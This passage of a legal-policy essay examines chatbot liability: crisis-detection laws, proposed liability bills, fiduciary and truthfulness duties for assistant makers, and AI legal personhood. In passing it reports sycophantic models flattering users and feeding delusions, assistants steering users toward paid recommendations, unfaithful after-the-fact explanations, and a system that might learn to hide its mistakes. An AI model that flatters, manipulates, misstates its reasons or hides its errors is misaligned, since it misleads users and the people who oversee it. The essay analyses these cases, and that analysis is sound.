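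Peart and colleagues identify a more basic weakness. The crisis duties apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and many people in trouble never say so directly. They mention poor sleep in one message and a missed class in another. Four of the six models the researchers tested almost always fell short when the signs were scattered like this. A company could follow both laws and still run one of those models. California's yearly reports may not reveal the problem, because they count the referrals a company made and not the people its chatbot missed.

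A law that required companies to detect indirect distress would push them to analyse everything that users write about their lives. False alarms would also be common, since most people who sleep badly are not in danger. Testing models on scattered warning signs before release, and publishing the results, seems a better first step than making companies liable for every sign they overlook.

### Proposals that have not become law

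Several American politicians want to go beyond notices and protocols. As of early December 2026, none of the following proposals is law.

The federal SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. A separate plan from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

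The focus on third parties has some merit. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, had not accepted any terms of use or seen any disclaimer. But a rule limited to third parties would not help Winters or Adam Raine's parents, whose complaints concern what ChatGPT told its own user. The word "actions" could also be a problem. It clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a computer network. A company would certainly argue that it does not cover statements, such as a search summary that falsely calls a man a sex offender, and the outcome would depend on the final wording.

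Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI under existing law and also asking for new legislation. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that he wants technology companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity" to face heavy fines, pay victims and undergo outside monitoring. He has accused OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University.

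Much would depend on what "participate" means. A person usually has to know about a crime, or intend it, to be an accomplice. A chatbot has no intent that a court recognises, so the law would need some other test. If it were enough to answer a question that later helped a criminal, a company could be fined because its chatbot explained how a lock works. A narrower rule could apply where the user had made the plan clear in the conversation and the chatbot kept helping. The chat log would usually show whether that had happened. Under that rule, OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case, that it could not have known what the gunman planned, would depend on what he had typed.

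## Proposals to give chatbots or their makers an adviser's duties

The new laws on chatbots mostly require notices, tests and safer design. They do not make a chatbot's maker put users' interests before its own, as a lawyer or trustee must, and they impose no general duty to give true answers. Scholars have proposed both duties, and some have considered whether the system itself could be held responsible for its claims.

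### Advisers by design

A fiduciary must act loyally and carefully for another person, usually because that person has to trust them with something important. Doctors, lawyers and accountants may not use what their clients tell them against those clients, and they generally can't defend doing so as free speech. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the American law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should owe similar duties, scaled to the trust they invite, because they also hold sensitive information and encourage people to trust them.

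Balkin was concerned with what companies do with their users' information. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) also considers the advice users get. He argues that an assistant designed to seem like an attentive, competent adviser acquires an adviser's responsibilities. One objection is that a chatbot is a tool like a hammer, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that a hammer does not guide its owner through questions of health, money and relationships, and that the duties can fall on the companies behind the chatbot.

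Companies often encourage this kind of trust while warning users against it. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) quotes Microsoft's description of its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant, personal planner, and creative partner at your side". Microsoft also told users to double-check the facts before acting on the chatbot's answers.

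Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company is a fiduciary if it has power over a person's interests and has undertaken to act in them, and the person reasonably relies on it. Power alone is not enough, since employers have it over their staff. Lange argues that developers give this undertaking through the design of their assistants, and that it can bind them even if their terms of use deny it. The strength of the undertaking depends on what the assistant is for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long people are meant to use it. A general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months and entrusted it with personal information.

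Lange's argument seems stronger than Erickson's because it relies less on the chatbot's human-like manner. People trusted Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' human-like chatbot practically no more than the plain one. Months of shared history are a better reason to expect loyalty, and a court could check that history in the logs. But the duties Lange proposes would probably not have covered Jake Moffatt, who asked an airline's chatbot about a single trip. They would not have covered Ashley MacIsaac either, because he was not the user.

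Lange lists four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of care, a developer has to look for harm that builds up too gradually for users to notice. If it could find such a pattern and doesn't look, it is in breach even if nobody has been hurt. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update in April 2025, which would be hard to defend by this standard. Using thumbs-up ratings would also be a failure of care at first, because ratings are an imperfect guide to what is good for users. It would become disloyal if OpenAI knew the ratings were misleading and kept using them because correcting the problem would reduce engagement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests carelessness more than disloyalty.

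Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may change an assistant. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant argue with users more, for their own good, even though it expects to lose engagement, and that announces the change in advance. Lange thinks this would still wrong people who had built their work around the old version, because they never authorised the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. Erickson wants an assistant that will "gently challenge the user's impulses", so a developer that followed his advice could break Lange's rule. Lange suggests letting users choose between settings where possible.

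### A loan recommendation that the lender paid for

Erickson gives the example of an assistant that advises on small-business loans while its maker takes money from payday lenders. Suppose a baker who has used an assistant for months to manage her accounts asks it where to borrow $10,000 for a year. Lender A would charge her $1,200 in interest and Lender B would charge $3,000, but B pays the assistant's maker $300 for each new customer. The assistant recommends B, describes it accurately and mentions A only briefly.

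Under ordinary consumer law, the baker would have to argue that a set of true statements misled her. To recover the extra $1,800, she would normally also have to show that she would otherwise have chosen A. The experiments on commercial persuasion suggest that this kind of steering works, but they cannot prove that it changed her choice.

Under a fiduciary rule, the payment itself is the problem. Lange draws a comparison with a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. The trustee has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under a conflict of interest. The baker would therefore have a complaint even if B were the better loan for her, for example because A would have paid out too late. Courts in common-law countries can also make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profit, in this case $300, without proof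 of any loss.

Erickson would require the maker either to disclose the payment, stop taking it or refuse to give the advice. Disclosure is the cheapest option and probably the least effective, since "Sponsored" labels made little difference in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. Under Lange's stricter rule, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, or keep it from affecting the advice, and if that is impossible it must stop the activity.

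The maker could eliminate the conflict by refusing money from lenders. It could neutralise the conflict by keeping the staff who design the recommendations from knowing who pays, and by having independent reviewers check the results. Charging every lender the same $300 would remove the reason to prefer B to A, but the maker would still earn nothing if the assistant advised the baker not to borrow. If none of this worked, the assistant would have to stop recommending loans.

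*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that three American advocacy groups wrote for legislators to adapt, takes almost the opposite approach. It treats chatbots as products and would prohibit any wording that implies their output is equivalent to that of a licensed professional or a "certified financial fiduciary". It would not require a chatbot that seems like an adviser to behave like one, so the maker in the example could comply with the ban and still take the $300. A draft federal bill from the Consumer Federation of America (2026), dated 9 July, contains nearly the same ban.

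Another part of the model law would be more useful to the baker. It would stop companies from using a person's chats to decide which products to advertise to them, and it defines an advertisement as any statement that promotes a product in exchange for payment. Read literally, this would prohibit the paid recommendation of lender B, because the assistant chose that lender in response to her question. The rule would be much easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty, since nobody would have to decide what was best for her. But unlike a duty of loyalty, it would not apply if the assistant recommended the maker's own loans, because no seller would be paying the maker.

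### Loyalty to users and loyalty to shareholders

The best-known critics of Balkin's proposal are Khan and Pozen, who wrote *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They point out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. A less addictive site would be better for users but would probably earn less. Khan and Pozen fear that a duty to users would either leave directors with two duties they could not both meet or give way whenever it threatened profits.

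In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that this objection confuses the company with its directors. The company would owe a duty to its users, and the directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where the largest technology companies tend to be incorporated, directors may pursue profit only by lawful means, so if the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to make the company comply. Courts also give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for shareholders in the long run. Outside corporate takeovers, scholars know of only one decision that faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value, a 1919 case against Ford.

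Tuch adds that large financial companies already operate under this arrangement. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, often acts as their fiduciary while its directors answer to shareholders.

This seems a good answer to the legal objection, but the company still has a financial reason to be disloyal. Khan and Pozen note in *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, that Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers. Makers of assistants also sell subscriptions, so they have more reason to please users, but the flattering update showed that what pleases users doesn't always serve them. Lange thinks the conflict is harder to isolate in an assistant than the one created by a financial adviser's commission, because the company may train the model to increase the same engagement that earns it money. Tuch accepts that strict duties might force companies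 to change their business models, and thinks that could be desirable.

Another of Khan and Pozen's objections is weaker when applied to assistants than to Facebook. They argued that Facebook gives people access to a communications network and does not offer the expert, individual judgement that doctors and lawyers provide. An assistant that reads the baker's accounts and recommends a loan offers something very like that judgement.

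Enforcement is less certain. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* pointed out that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, and argued that the idea's value was as a framework for legislation. Lange mostly proposes changes inside companies, such as separating the teams that pursue engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, and recording the reasons for important decisions. Outside reviewers would have access to the company's training data and cost estimates and could publish what they found, but without a law, a company could refuse to let them in.

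A regulator could probably enforce loyalty most easily where money changes hands, because the lender's payments leave contracts and invoices. Showing that engagement had shaped a training decision would be much harder. Balkin mentions a suggestion by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain that companies could volunteer for fiduciary status in return for tax breaks or legal immunities. If the immunity covered injury claims like the one Scott Winters has brought against OpenAI, users would lose more than they gained.

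### A duty to be truthful

Erickson accepts that even a loyal fiduciary will make honest mistakes. The baker's assistant might take no payments and still invent an interest rate. A duty of truthfulness would address that, and it could also protect people harmed by what a chatbot tells somebody else.

Owain Evans and colleagues proposed such standards in *Truthful AI* (2021), a year before ChatGPT appeared. They argued that society could set more precise standards of truthfulness for AI than it does for people, and raise them over time. Laws on fraud and perjury mostly deal with lies, but it can be hard to say whether an AI system has lied. Evans and colleagues therefore suggested a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", a category that is broader than lies and easier to assess. They also proposed new institutions to evaluate AI systems before and after release.

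Wachter and colleagues worry more about "careless speech" than about obvious falsehoods. They use the term for confident, plausible text that contains small errors, oversimplifies or leans to one side. One such answer may not do enough harm to justify a lawsuit, but the researchers fear that many will degrade what a society knows. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They propose that providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial applications built on them, have a legal duty to minimise careless speech.

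A false statement about a doctor's title would probably count under either proposal. An answer like the pitch for lender B, in which every sentence is true but the overall picture is wrong, would be hard to call a negligent falsehood but could well be careless speech. The negligent falsehood standard is narrower, but it has the advantage that an evaluator can check one claim at a time.

Neither duty could sensibly require perfect accuracy, since Kalai and colleagues showed that a model which always answers will make some errors. A regulator could instead measure how often a model gives false answers, and allow it to decline questions. Suppose the regulator asks two models 2,000 questions with known answers. One answers them all and gets 200 wrong, while the other declines 300 and gets 50 of the rest wrong. The first would score higher on most benchmarks because it gives more correct answers,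 1,800 against 1,650. The second would do better under a duty of truthfulness because it gives a quarter as many false ones. Such a test could counter the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame for some hallucinations.

### Who would judge what is true

Many questions have answers that someone can look up, such as whether a doctor has completed specialist training or whether an airline gives refunds after a flight. Courts already settle questions like these. It is much harder to judge answers to questions that experts dispute, such as whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A flat "yes" or "no" would claim more than the evidence supports. A description of the disagreement could be accurate, but two economists might not agree on that description either.

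Wachter and colleagues want providers to use plural and representative sources and to align their language models with the truth through open, democratic processes. They object that models now tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training text, which makes truth a matter of popularity, but a democratic process could do the same. Requiring models to represent many sources could also give a false claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, more prominence than it deserves. Wachter and colleagues would also require models to match "ground truth", which should exclude that claim, but somebody would still have to decide which questions are settled.

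*Truthful AI* warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. An official who could penalise an assistant for its account of an election would have great power over what voters read. Early standards also set precedents for a time when AI systems may produce far more of what people read.

A regulator could reduce this danger by setting rules for how an assistant presents disputed claims, without ruling on the disputes themselves. Wachter and colleagues note that scientists and teachers have an ethical responsibility to communicate uncertainty and criticism. A regulator could require the same of assistants and test whether their confidence matches their accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers that an assistant gives as 90% certain should be right. The regulator could run this test using only questions with undisputed answers, but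 it would then learn less about how the assistant handles disputed ones.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

A company could try to avoid a duty of truthfulness by arguing that its chatbot makes no claims and only produces text. Philosophers disagree about this. On one view, asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth. In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, Boyd (2026) imagines a friend who confidently gives him directions, adds that he is only human, and turns out to be completely wrong. The friend still owes him an apology. If he was worried about being wrong, he could have kept quiet or taken the directions back. It is hard to see how a chatbot could owe anyone an apology, even though it can write one.

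Other philosophers argue that a speaker must intend to tell somebody something. Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers", because their true answers result from probability and training, not from any intention to be truthful. They compare the models' output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The comparison is imperfect because Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to manipulate people, while a model may not want anything.

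The opposing view is that the role words play in a conversation matters more than the intentions behind them. When Aesthetify's chatbot answered that the two doctors were specialists, the user could have asked for evidence or acted on the answer, and the chatbot could have withdrawn it. People treat each other's assertions the same way, and they can't see each other's intentions either. If this is enough to make an answer an assertion, chatbots make assertions all the time.

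It may be better to think of the company as making the assertion through its chatbot. Similarly, a railway can use an automatic announcement to tell passengers that a train is late, even if no employee knows it is. The German judgments against Aesthetify and Google are broadly consistent with this view, and neither court had to decide whether a machine can assert anything.

The philosophical dispute matters less for liability than it might seem. The maker of a faulty thermometer can be liable to a patient who relied on it, even though a thermometer asserts nothing. Boyd points out that companies choose whichever account suits them. Google argued in Munich that its AI only conveyed what other people had written, while Character Technologies wanted its chatbots' output to count as free speech. He thinks neither account lets them avoid responsibility. A company must answer for output that is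 its system's own, and it has obligations to other people if the system only repeats their work.

### Could the chatbot itself answer?

A chatbot will offer reasons for an answer whenever someone asks, but this may not satisfy the first part of Kun's test, giving information about what it did. A model produces such an explanation in much the same way as it produced the original answer. Unless it can consult a record of what happened, nothing ensures that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. If a patient had asked Aesthetify's chatbot why it called the doctors specialists, it might have replied that the clinic's website described them that way, whether or not that was the reason. The alleged confession by Google's AI in Robby Starbuck's case has the same weakness.

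People also invent reasons after the fact, but a court can at least compare a person's account with what they knew and wanted at the time. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterward because it can affect the answer, but it can still leave out something important, such as the influence of a leading question.

People can easily discuss things with a chatbot, but it is hard to learn from the discussion because a sycophantic model may accept whatever explanation the questioner seems to prefer.

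Auditors don't have to rely on a system's description of itself. Kun describes an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. The auditors checked whether the company had used demographic data to train its models, and whether it correctly tested for groups with a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's. The company, rather than its software, answered the auditors' questions, and employees helped them with the code. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors published it, and the software passed.

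Sanctions are the biggest obstacle. In Kun's account, the threat of a sanction makes an agent take part in the process, accept judgement and change. That works on people and companies because they have something to lose. A chatbot has no money to pay a fine. Its owner can switch it off or retrain it, which may well prevent another false answer, but this repairs the chatbot rather than deterring it. It is also unclear what exactly would be punished, since the same model can run in thousands of other conversations and a new version may soon replace it. A future system that foresaw penalties and changed its behaviour to avoid them would come closer to meeting Kun's test, though it might also learn to hide its mistakes.

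### Legal personhood and who would pay

For a chatbot to be liable, the law would have to treat it as a person. Air Canada seemed to suggest that its chatbot was one when it denied responsibility for it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that most legal systems distinguish between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. AI systems are objects in every jurisdiction that has addressed the question. When an object causes harm, courts usually look for a person who is responsible for it, such as a dog's owner. In the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, naming the casks as the defendant let the court decide who should have them, but the court did not hold the wine responsible.

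Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that people often confuse. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, but only recognises human beings, who are persons because of what they are. This recognition is called "legal identity" and brings basic rights such as life, due process, free speech and freedom from slavery.

The paper is mainly about future systems. Alexander and colleagues worry that the law will become incoherent if it treats very human-like machines as objects. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which the law does not allow with an object. They think courts may be able to manage today's liability cases while still treating AI as an object.

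Making a chatbot a legal person could easily shield the company behind it from liability. Suppose an airline made its chatbot a legal person with $1 million of its own, and 10,000 passengers each lost as much as Moffatt did, about $6.5 million in all. They would get back roughly 15 cents on the dollar, and the airline would keep the fares. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or by keeping the airline liable as well. But if the airline remained fully liable, the passengers would gain little from being able to sue its chatbot too.

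Legal identity might also have prevented Aesthetify from switching off or reworking its chatbot, if that identity had included a right to life and due process. An AI system might one day deserve such rights, but the reasons would have little to do with compensating people it had misled.

Making a chatbot a legal person would not necessarily protect its maker from liability. Employees are legal persons, and their employers are still vicariously liable for many of their wrongs. English courts could in principle extend that rule to chatbots with legal personhood, making a company liable for its chatbot's wrongs even if none of its staff had been careless.
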